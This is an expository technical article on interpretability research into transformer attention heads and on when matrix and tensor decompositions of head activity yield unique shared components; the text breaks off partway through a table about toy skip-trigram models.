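# Decomposing attention heads into shared components across a transformer

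## Attention heads and why one head is not one behavior

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has two kinds of layers. MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each token separately, while attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* running in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that appears in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total.

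Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, began studying individual heads early on, and they can say what some heads do. But one behavior often involves several heads, and one head often takes part in several behaviors. Researchers therefore factor the activity, outputs or weights of many heads into *shared components*, using tools such as independent component analysis, tensor decomposition and dictionary learning. A shared component is a pattern in which several heads take part, and each head's *loading* measures how strongly it does so.

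### What an attention layer computes

The usual notation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position $i$, the model keeps a running vector $x_i$ of width $d$, called the *residual stream*. A layer reads from this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a new vector, and information passes between layers only through the residual stream.

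Head $h$ has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$, shrink the residual stream to a small space of dimension $d_{head}$, often 64 or 128, and the fourth, $W_O^h$, expands the result back to width $d$. The head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the current token's vector by $W_Q^h$ to get a query, and the vectors of that token and all earlier ones by $W_K^h$ to get keys.
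2. The dot product of query $i$ with key $j$ gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A^h_{ij}$ that add up to one. These weights are the head's *attention pattern*, and a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights.
3. It multiplies each token's vector by $W_V^h$ to get a value, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O^h$.

Since the matrices only ever act in pairs, two products describe the whole head:

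$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$$

$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j$$

The first product, the *QK circuit*, determines where the head attends, and the second, the *OV circuit*, determines what it copies and writes. The formulas leave out biases, normalization and a constant scale. Many newer models also insert a rotation into the QK circuit that depends on the distance between the two tokens. With the attention patterns held fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors $x_j$, so the OV circuit can be studied with linear algebra. The QK circuit is harder to study because the softmax is nonlinear.

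Engineers usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which gives the sum above. Later layers receive only this sum. They can pick out one head's contribution if that head writes in directions the other heads don't use. This is easy to arrange because each head writes to such a small subspace, but the architecture doesn't require it.

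### Explaining behavior head by head

The best-known type of attention head is the *induction head*. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises its probability as the next token. This works because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already added information at the position of "Potter" that the token before it was "Harry". The induction head's query for "Harry" then matches the key at "Potter". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one, as expected for a mechanism that needs two heads in sequence.

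Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely. They studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 *ablations*, each removing a single head to see what changed. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability of small attention-only models to predict better as the context grows, but only correlational evidence for large models. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, have since distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise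 have repeated verbatim.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example, a circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, let the change reach only chosen later parts of the model, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. The circuit they found contains 26 heads in seven roles.

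| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pass the signal on, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
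| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their probability |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of its margin between the two names. The circuit is still a standard reference case, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists its heads by the same roles.

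The circuit also shows the limits of explaining a model head by head. Each role belongs to a group of heads. The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position, a function that the definition of an induction head does not include. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5% because the backup heads took over, so a small ablation effect does not prove that a head was inactive. A search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 87% of the original margin. Those sets usually mixed heads from several roles.

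### One head with several jobs

A study of one task can also miss what a head does on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for browsing a head's attention over ordinary text and used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head was already known to help measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second piece to the first when the tokenizer splits a number or a long word, such as 1776 into "1" and "776", or "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability".

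The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so the model probably handles them separately too. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses. They have not yet split the head into three simpler ones and shown that these add up to the original. The individual behaviors also had unexpected limits. For example, the head attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later years, which the researchers discovered only by testing the years one by one.

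Earlier work had described another head in the same model as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The features (directions with a readable meaning) for these cases are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one behavior, though they are not fully convinced. The number of behaviors a head has therefore depends partly on how general a description one accepts. Factoring heads requires choosing a level of generality, and that choice is usually left unstated.

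A third case shows how tidy prompts can mislead. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as all belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, a mid-layer head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. This pattern was hard to see in ordinary text, and it covers at best part of what the head does with places.

### One job for several heads

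*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger mechanism that includes the line-width head. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to compute how many characters remain before it must break the line. Several *boundary heads*, usually in sets of about three, compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines, and each responds most at a different distance from the limit. The output of one of these heads is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes every value in the relevant range.

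Several heads also work together to count the characters. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since the model represents the count as a curve through several dimensions. A single head outputs a weighted average of its inputs passed through a linear map, so it cannot add much curvature that the inputs lack. Several heads can add that curvature together, with each contributing a nearly straight piece.

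In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small four-layer model. One head in its second attention layer looks like a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Most other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly. When the researchers removed a single component of the layer's query weights that spans all the heads, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. The heads seem to carry forward largely different information, so they are probably not just redundant copies.

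### Distributed behavior and attention superposition

In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term *attention superposition* for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it distributes them across. The term is an analogy with neurons, where networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. A behavior that several heads carry out together is *distributed across heads*, but that alone doesn't imply that the layer implements more computations than it has heads, since twelve heads could share one behavior.

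A head can have several jobs without superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head writes in many directions, so it can put years in one and split words in another, and later layers can separate them using that head's output alone.

Researchers disagree about how common superposition proper is. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that it is widespread. They cite, among other evidence, an inspection of every head in GPT-2 Small suggesting that most heads have no clear interpretation of their own. They also trained a sparse replacement for attention layers and found that about a quarter of its learned units were spread over several original heads.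 In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report "significant evidence" for superposition from a sparse model of an attention layer with 100,000 features. When they tied each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

However, Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they suspected superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They did not count the boundary heads as an example, because each makes sense by itself.

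Part of the disagreement is about words. Jermyn and colleagues use "superposition" for features that spread across heads, which is called "distribution" in the narrower vocabulary. There is good evidence for distribution. Testing the stricter claim of superposition requires counting a layer's behaviors. If each of 100,000 learned features counts as a behavior, every layer is automatically in superposition, but whether they should count is itself in doubt. A head that no one can interpret is weak evidence either way, since it may be doing one thing that is too general for anyone to have described yet.

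### Four things to decompose

If heads are the wrong units, a researcher has to choose what to factor instead, and that choice limits what a component can be. The most compact option is a table of activity with one row per head and one column per token. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) fills such a table for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using the length of each head's output vector on about 49,000 tokens. Because the table covers every layer, a component can include heads from any of them. However, the length measures only the size of a head's output, not its content.

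Another method uses no text and stacks the heads' weight matrices into one large array. This array can also span layers, since all heads read from and write to the same residual stream. Li and colleagues use the weights in a related way, to measure how strongly an earlier head's output directions line up with the directions a later head reads. Weights cover behaviors that a sample of text may not trigger, but they also include directions that real text hardly uses.

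Dictionary learning usually starts from an attention layer's output vectors and describes each as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list of directions. This preserves the direction in which the layer writes, but the layer has already added its heads' outputs together, so the researcher has to work out afterwards which heads contributed. Components normally stay within one layer, but Jermyn and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the value vectors of two layers of an 18-layer model. At equal error, it needed roughly half as many active entries as two separate dictionaries did, which they take as evidence that some representations span layers.

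Parameter decomposition, the approach of Bushnaq and colleagues, splits a model's weights into pieces and tests whether the model's output is preserved when each piece is removed. Each piece lies within one weight matrix but can span all the heads in a layer. Pieces have to be clustered into larger components to span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for this clustering but rarely needed it.

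Each of these procedures can only return components of the form it allows. The substitute layers of He and colleagues let each unit write in only one direction, but an induction head can copy almost any token, which requires many directions. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, their method found one unit for induction on the word "you", another for last names and another for abbreviations. The "you" unit draws almost equally on two original heads that both do induction. Luger and colleagues suspect that behaviors like this might be better understood whole. The model may treat "you" separately, or it may have one general copying operation that the method split up because each unit could write in only one direction. The same uncertainty applies to every shared component in this literature. It may be a *computational unit*, a part the model uses, so that intervening on it changes behavior in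 the way its description predicts, or it may be a product of the method that found it.

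## What each factorization assumes and when its answer is unique

Suppose a researcher records one number for each of $H$ heads in each of $N$ contexts, such as how strongly the head responds at a given token. The numbers form a table $X$ with one row per head and one column per context. Most methods for finding shared components approximate this table as a product of two others:

$$X \approx LS, \qquad x_{hn} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ell_{hr}\, s_{rn}$$

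Here $R$ is the number of components. Column $r$ of $L$ lists the head loadings of component $r$, and row $r$ of $S$ gives its *activity*, meaning how strongly the component is present in each context.

The product doesn't determine the components. For any invertible $R \times R$ matrix $Q$,

$$LS = (LQ)(Q^{-1}S)$$

A researcher can therefore mix the columns of $L$, undo the mixing in $S$, and get different components with exactly the same fit. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this problem to introduce uniqueness. Because all the mixtures fit equally well, only an assumption about the components can narrow the choice. A decomposition is *identifiable* when its assumptions leave one answer, apart from the order and scale of the components.

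| Method | What it assumes about the components |
|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) | Their loadings are orthogonal, and so are their activities |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Their activities are statistically independent and not Gaussian |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Their loadings and activities are never negative |
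| CP tensor decomposition | The data have a third side, along which each component keeps its pattern and changes only in strength |
| Tucker tensor decomposition | Each side of the data has its own few components, which combine freely |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Only a few of them are active in each context |

Identifiability theorems guarantee that a method recovers the true components if those components generated the data in the assumed way. If the data arose differently, the method still returns an answer, which may even be unique, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

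### Orthogonal components: SVD and PCA

A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Three heads take part in two motifs. Motif A has loadings (2,1,0), so it uses head 1 strongly, head 2 weakly and head 3 not at all. Motif B has loadings (0,1,2). The researcher observes one context with A alone, one with B alone and one with both:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

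SVD writes the table as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the *singular values*, which give the size of each component. The $k$ largest components together form the best approximation of $X$ with $k$ components. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2008) points out that SVD has a unique answer only because it requires orthogonality, and only if the singular values are all different.

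On the example, SVD returns the directions (1,1,1), with singular value 4.24, and (1,0,−1), with singular value 2. The first is half the sum of motifs A and B, and the second is half their difference, so neither is a motif. SVD could not have returned both motifs, because its directions must be orthogonal and the motifs overlap at head 2. PCA, which subtracts each head's average before doing the same calculation, finds the same two directions in the opposite order.

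Someone who interpreted each of these components as a mechanism would report one that uses all three heads equally and another that gives heads 1 and 3 opposite signs. SVD still correctly finds that two components are enough, and it identifies the plane that contains both motifs. The other methods can then search that plane for better axes.

### Independent activities: ICA

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible. PCA achieves this only "up to the second order", so its components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0) with equal probability. The two numbers are uncorrelated, but whenever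 one is non-zero, the other must be zero.

Their standard illustration is a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings. In a table of head activity, the heads are the microphones and the components are the speakers. Hyvärinen and Oja explain the method through the central limit theorem: a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than each signal is. ICA therefore looks for weights $w$ that make the combination $y = w^\top x$ as *non*-Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is kurtosis, which for a signal with mean zero is

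$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = E[y^4] - 3\,(E[y^2])^2$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian signal and large for a signal that is usually near zero with occasional bursts. A component that matters on only a few tokens would have large excess kurtosis, so it's a favorable case for ICA.

Comon proved that if the activities are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the loadings apart from order and scale (including sign). *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof. If two activities are Gaussian, the method fails because their joint distribution, after rescaling, looks the same from every angle and so contains no information about the original axes.

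The classical theorem also requires at least as many observed signals as components. A table with one row per head would fail this requirement if the layer had more behaviors than heads. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, work out exactly when the loadings remain identifiable with more components than signals. Even then, the loadings don't directly give the activities, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse to undo the mixing.

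In the three-head example, A has activities (1,0,1) and B has (0,1,1). Their correlation is −0.5, so they aren't independent. Many ICA algorithms force their components to be uncorrelated, so they cannot return both true activities. Adding a fourth, equally frequent context in which neither motif occurs changes the text but not how the heads work. The two activities then become exactly independent, and the theorem guarantees that the data determine A and B.

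The researcher can also transpose the table before running ICA, which moves the independence assumption from the activities to the head loadings. Components are then independent if knowing how strongly a head takes part in one gives no information about how strongly it takes part in another.

### Non-negative parts: NMF

NMF minimizes $\|X - LS\|^2$ with no negative entries in $L$ or $S$, so components can add to each other but never cancel. Fu and colleagues trace the method's popularity to a 1999 paper by Lee and Seung, who applied it to images of faces and got components that looked like noses, ears and eyes.

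On the three-head example, NMF with two components recovers A and B, and a short argument shows that it has no other exact answer. Since two components must reproduce the whole table, both lie in the plane of the data, so each has the form

$$xA + yB = (2x,\; x+y,\; 2y)$$

Neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative, because one head would then have a negative loading, so both components lie in the wedge between A and B. The data include A alone and B alone, which are the edges of that wedge. Two components in the wedge can produce both edges only if they lie along those edges.

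Now suppose that the motifs always occur together. The three contexts contain 2A + B, A + 2B and A + B, so the columns are (4,3,2), (2,3,4) and (2,2,2). A and B still reproduce them exactly, but so do (4,3,2) and (2,3,4), since one third of each adds up to (2,2,2). Infinitely many pairs in between, such as (3,2,1) with (1,2,3), are also exact. NMF will return one of these exact answers, and which one may depend on its random initialization. SVD returns (1,1,1) and (1,0,−1) as before, so its answer is stable but wrong in both cases.

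Having contexts with a single motif doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. If the true motifs were (3,2,1) and (1,2,3), and the data showed each alone and both together, NMF could still return A = (2,1,0) and B = (0,1,2), because (3,2,1) equals 1.5A + 0.5B and (1,2,3) equals 0.5A + 1.5B. The original example has a unique answer because each motif also leaves out one head.

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden study the general problem by picturing the components as the edges of a cone that must contain all the data and stay within the non-negative region. If the data lie strictly inside that region, the edges can usually be moved, which gives a different factorization. They prove uniqueness for collections of images that include every combination of parts and positions, provided each part in each position has a pixel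 that lights up only for it.

To test this, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 stick figures, each with four limbs that could take four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's program on them. It separated all 16 limb positions. The torso, which appears in every image, violated the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several limb components. Donoho and Stodden had expected this because a part that is always present can be added to any of the others without affecting the fit.

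Later work calls the requirement of pure examples *separability*. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to satellite imaging, where researchers assume that for every material on the ground, some pixel shows only that material. A full guarantee requires the same on the other side of the table, so every component must also have some head that takes part in it and in no other. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability on both sides as a strong condition that most datasets don't meet.

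A weaker condition also suffices for uniqueness, which is that both factors are *sufficiently scattered*. This means that the cone spanned by the columns of $S$ contains a certain round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region, and so does the cone spanned by the rows of $L$. The condition still requires many exact zeros. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), each component must be absent from at least $R-1$ contexts. The same rule applied to $L$ means that each component must have zero loading on at least $R-1$ heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so a factorization of one layer into ten components could meet the condition only if each component had zero loading on at least nine heads and therefore involved at most three.

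*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) points out that one side of the table often has enough zeros and the other doesn't. Researchers then add a further preference. Minimum-volume NMF, for example, picks the narrowest cone that contains the data. On the table where the motifs always occur together, the narrowest pair is (4,3,2) with (2,3,4), so the method gives a single answer, but that answer is the mixtures, not the motifs.

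### Data with a third side: CP and Tucker

Tensor methods factor arrays with three or more sides, and the additional side can remove the freedom to mix. Suppose that the researcher records the same three contexts under two conditions, such as an original and an edited version of each prompt. The original prompts give the table in which the motifs always occur together. In the edited prompts, A is unchanged and B is twice as strong:

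| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | (4,3,2) | (2,3,4) | (2,2,2) |
| Edited prompts | (4,4,4) | (2,5,8) | (2,3,4) |

The CP decomposition, also known as CANDECOMP or PARAFAC, gives each component one pattern per side of the array:

$$x_{hnm} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ell_{hr}\, s_{rn}\, c_{mr}$$

Here $c_{mr}$ is the strength of component $r$ under condition $m$. The pair (4,3,2) and (2,3,4) no longer fits the data, because it describes context 1 as the component (4,3,2) alone. Editing the prompt could then only rescale that column, but the column changes to (4,4,4), which is not a multiple of (4,3,2).

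The other mixtures fail for a similar reason. A single linear map takes every column in the upper row to the one below it. Within the plane of the data, this map leaves A as it is and doubles B. A linear map's *eigenvectors* are the directions it only stretches. Because this map stretches A and B by different factors, no mixture of them is an eigenvector. The data therefore determine both motifs, without the need to assume pure contexts, independence or non-negative numbers. If the edit had doubled A as well, the map would stretch every direction in the plane equally, and all the mixtures would be possible again.

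Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, builds a proof of the general result on this kind of eigenvector argument. Joseph Kruskal had published the theorem in 1977. It uses the *k-rank* of a matrix, which is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. Write $k_L$ for the k-rank of the loading matrix, $k_S$ for that of the activities (with one column per component) and $k_C$ for that of the condition strengths. The decomposition is unique, apart from order and scale, if

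$$k_L + k_S + k_C \ge 2R + 2$$

In the example, all three k-ranks are 2 and $R$ is 2, so both sides equal 6. If A and B had both doubled, the two columns of condition strengths would be identical, $k_C$ would fall to 1, and the sum would be only 5.

If two components have proportional patterns on any side, that side's k-rank is 1. The other two sides' k-ranks add up to at most $2R$, so the total cannot reach $2R+2$ in a model of any size. The theorem therefore does not apply if two components have the same relative loadings across heads, or if they rise and fall in proportion across all contexts. The decomposition is in fact not unique in these cases, because the two components can be replaced by mixtures of each other without changing the fit.

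Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Kolda and Bader report that ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, proved it necessary for two or three components but not for more. *Generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* replaces k-rank with ordinary rank and can prove uniqueness for some decompositions that fall below Kruskal's threshold.

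These theorems concern exact decompositions, and approximate ones have further problems. In CP, unlike SVD, the best single component need not appear among the best two, so raising $R$ by one may change all the components. A best approximation may also not exist, in which case the fit keeps improving while some components grow without limit and almost cancel each other. Kolda and Bader note that for some array sizes and numbers of components, this happens for a substantial share of all possible arrays. Large components with nearly the same pattern and opposite signs are a warning that it has happened.

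The Tucker decomposition is more flexible than CP. It gives each side its own set of components and adds a small *core* array $g$, which records how strongly each combination of them contributes:

$$x_{hnm} \approx \sum_{p,q,t} g_{pqt}\, a_{hp}\, b_{nq}\, c_{mt}$$

CP is the special case in which $g_{pqt}$ is zero unless $p$, $q$ and $t$ are equal. With a general core, the components are again not unique, because a researcher can apply any invertible transformation to the head components and cancel it in the core, and can do the same for the contexts and the conditions. The usual algorithm returns orthogonal components, which is a problem here as it was for earlier methods. Tucker is therefore useful for compressing data and for finding the subspace that a group of heads shares, but not for identifying individual directions in it. In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020)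 start from Tucker's formula to factor stacked QK matrices, then restrict it to CP.

Cordonnier and colleagues also note that attention scores don't uniquely determine a head's query and key weights, even before any factorization. Applying the same rotation to both sets of weights leaves every score unchanged, so two heads can attend identically even though their query matrices look unrelated. Factoring the product $W_{QK}^h$ avoids this problem because the rotations cancel.

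### Few active components: sparse dictionary learning

In dictionary learning, the learned list of directions, or dictionary, is a matrix $D$ with $m$ columns, which can outnumber the dimensions of the data. For data vectors $x_n$, such as an attention layer's outputs, the exact version of the problem is

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N}\; \sum_{n} \|x_n - D z_n\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in each } z_n$$

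The vector $z_n$ is the *code* of $x_n$. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that computes the code in one step and learns the dictionary by training. When the dictionary has more columns than $x_n$ has dimensions, many codes reproduce each vector, so we need sparsity to select one.

Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the *spark* of the dictionary $D$, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2k$, every vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer non-zero entries. If a vector had two such codes, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ would map it to zero, so those columns would be linearly dependent. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so checking this condition on a large trained dictionary is generally impractical.

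Recovering the dictionary also takes enough varied data. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen codes are enough for every dictionary that meets the spark condition, where $m$ is the number of dictionary entries and $k$ is the number active at a time. That is 4,050 examples for ten entries with two active, and about 78 billion for 100 entries with three active. These numbers guarantee uniqueness but don't estimate how many examples a typical problem requires. The same paper shows that sparse data usually have a unique dictionary once there are enough random samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. If the codes are sparse and diverse enough, any other dictionary that fits almost as well must be close to the true one.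 Part of this guarantee still holds when the learned dictionary has more entries than the true one.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a similar theorem for sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder keeps exactly $k$ entries active and reconstructs its data with zero error, its features are unique apart from order and scale. Autoencoders trained on language models always leave some error, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

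Real behaviors also need not be sparse in the required sense, and the three-head example shows how the sparsest answer can then be wrong. If codes must be non-negative, the sparsest exact answer for the original table with two dictionary entries is A and B, which needs four non-zero numbers in the codes. With three entries, A, B and (2,2,2) need only three. The third entry represents both motifs occurring together, although nothing else happens in that context. In the table where the motifs always occur together, A and B need six non-zero numbers, while the mixtures (4,3,2) and (2,3,4) need four. Both answers are valid under NMF, but minimizing the number of non-zero numbers selects the mixtures.

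### Which assumptions are doubtful for attention heads

The most obvious difficulty for ICA and NMF is that behaviors occur together. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads. If these groups were separate components, their activities would rise and fall together, because one step feeds the next. Components in successive layers of a circuit therefore violate ICA's assumption of independence. NMF also lacks pure contexts, in which only one component is active.

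Independence also fails when behaviors exclude each other. The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has one behavior for newlines and another for split words, and the two can hardly apply to the same token. Donoho and Stodden argue that an ICA model cannot be right for their stick figures, because a limb in one position cannot also be in another. They consider NMF the better match for such data, provided the other conditions hold.

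A researcher can partly fix the problem of co-occurrence by choosing the text. For example, repeated sequences of random tokens trigger induction but contain no names to move. Choosing the text is more promising than improving the algorithm, since no algorithm can separate two patterns that always occur together in the data. However, the components then describe the model's behavior on unusual text.

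Zeros are harder to obtain because a head's attention weights add up to one. The head has to attend somewhere even when doing so isn't useful, and it almost always writes something. A table of output lengths, such as the one Li and colleagues made for Llama-3.1-8B, therefore has practically no exact zeros. This background activity resembles the torso in the stick figures. Strictly positive data can still have a unique factorization when there are at least three components, but the zeros then have to be in the loadings and activities, which the researcher cannot observe directly.

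Using output lengths raises a more basic doubt about the formula $X \approx LS$, because the length of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their lengths. If A and B each make head 2 write a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are at right angles, the head's total output has length 1.41 rather than 2. The context with both motifs would then give (2, 1.41, 2), and reproducing the table exactly would require a third component that corresponds to no behavior and exists only because the researcher measured lengths.

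Heads can also oppose each other, as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 Small do. Lengths and attention weights are never negative, so they suit NMF, but they don't show this opposition, because a head that promotes a name and one that suppresses it can have the same entry in the table. Fu and colleagues describe a variant of NMF that allows negative loadings but not negative activities. This variant fits heads better but weakens the guarantee of a unique answer. Ordinary NMF has one answer for the original three-head table, while the variant also allows (3,1,−1) with (−1,1,3) and infinitely many others. The researcher has to add a criterion such as minimum volume to choose between them.

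Finally, the user must choose the number of components. The theorems assume this number is correct, and a wrong one can change what the components mean. With three components instead of two, NMF can reproduce the original table by making each head its own component, so the components are no longer shared between heads. Kolda and Bader say the usual procedure for CP is to fit models of several sizes until one looks good, and they warn that with noisy data the fit alone cannot determine the number.

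Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they applied ICA to the outputs of MLP layers. They extracted ten components from pooled text samples as templates, then looked for similar components in individual samples. In GPT-2, every template reappeared many times. In ChatGLM3-6B, a larger model, five of the ten never reappeared. Liu and colleagues suspect that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten components are too few for short texts. Another possible explanation is that the templates for the larger model may be poor summaries of what it does. Repeating the analysis with more components on longer texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

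## Small models built so that the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true components, so a researcher who factors its heads can't check the result against the right answer. Toy models partly solve this problem. The researcher trains a small network on an artificial task made up of known behaviors, then compares those behaviors with what the heads do or what a decomposition method finds. Most toy models of attention heads are designed to produce attention superposition by giving a layer more behaviors to learn than it has heads.

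### More skip-trigrams than heads

The usual behavior in these tasks is the *skip-trigram*, a pattern in which an earlier token and the current one jointly predict the next. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier in a text, "mind" becomes more likely after "in", and "bay" becomes more likely after "at".

One head has trouble implementing both of these because its OV circuit receives only the token that the head attends to. The head writes the same vector, $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{keep}}$, whether it attends to "keep" from "in" or from "at", so it can't promote a different continuation in each case. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term *OV-incoherent* for such skip-trigrams and used them to build a toy model.

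Anthropic's researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than by chance. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the trained model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that the heads held the skip-trigrams in superposition and warned against studying any head in isolation.

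Mathwin and colleagues, in *Gated Attention Blocks*, describe how two heads could hold three skip-trigrams. Take "keep … to → yourself" as the third. Only head 1 attends to "keep" from "in", only head 2 does so from "at", and both do so from "to". Suppose the heads change the *logits* (the scores of possible next tokens) as follows:

| | "mind" | "bay" | "yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +3 | −3 | +2 |
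| Head 2 | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | +4 |

Each head alone promotes its own word, and the two together promote "yourself". No single head is responsible for the third skip-trigram.

### The copying-head objection

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported a different solution. After studying a simpler model, the researchers found that two heads are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, with zero loss:

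1. A *copying head* always attends to the current token and promotes the word that would complete the skip-trigram. It promotes "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" has occurred.
2. A *negative copying head* attends to "keep" if it is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what the copying head writes.

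Writing $\beta$ for the size of the change in a logit, we can check all four cases:

| Text | Copying head | Negative copying head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" earlier, now "in" | $+\beta$ for "mind" | 0 | $+\beta$ for "mind" |
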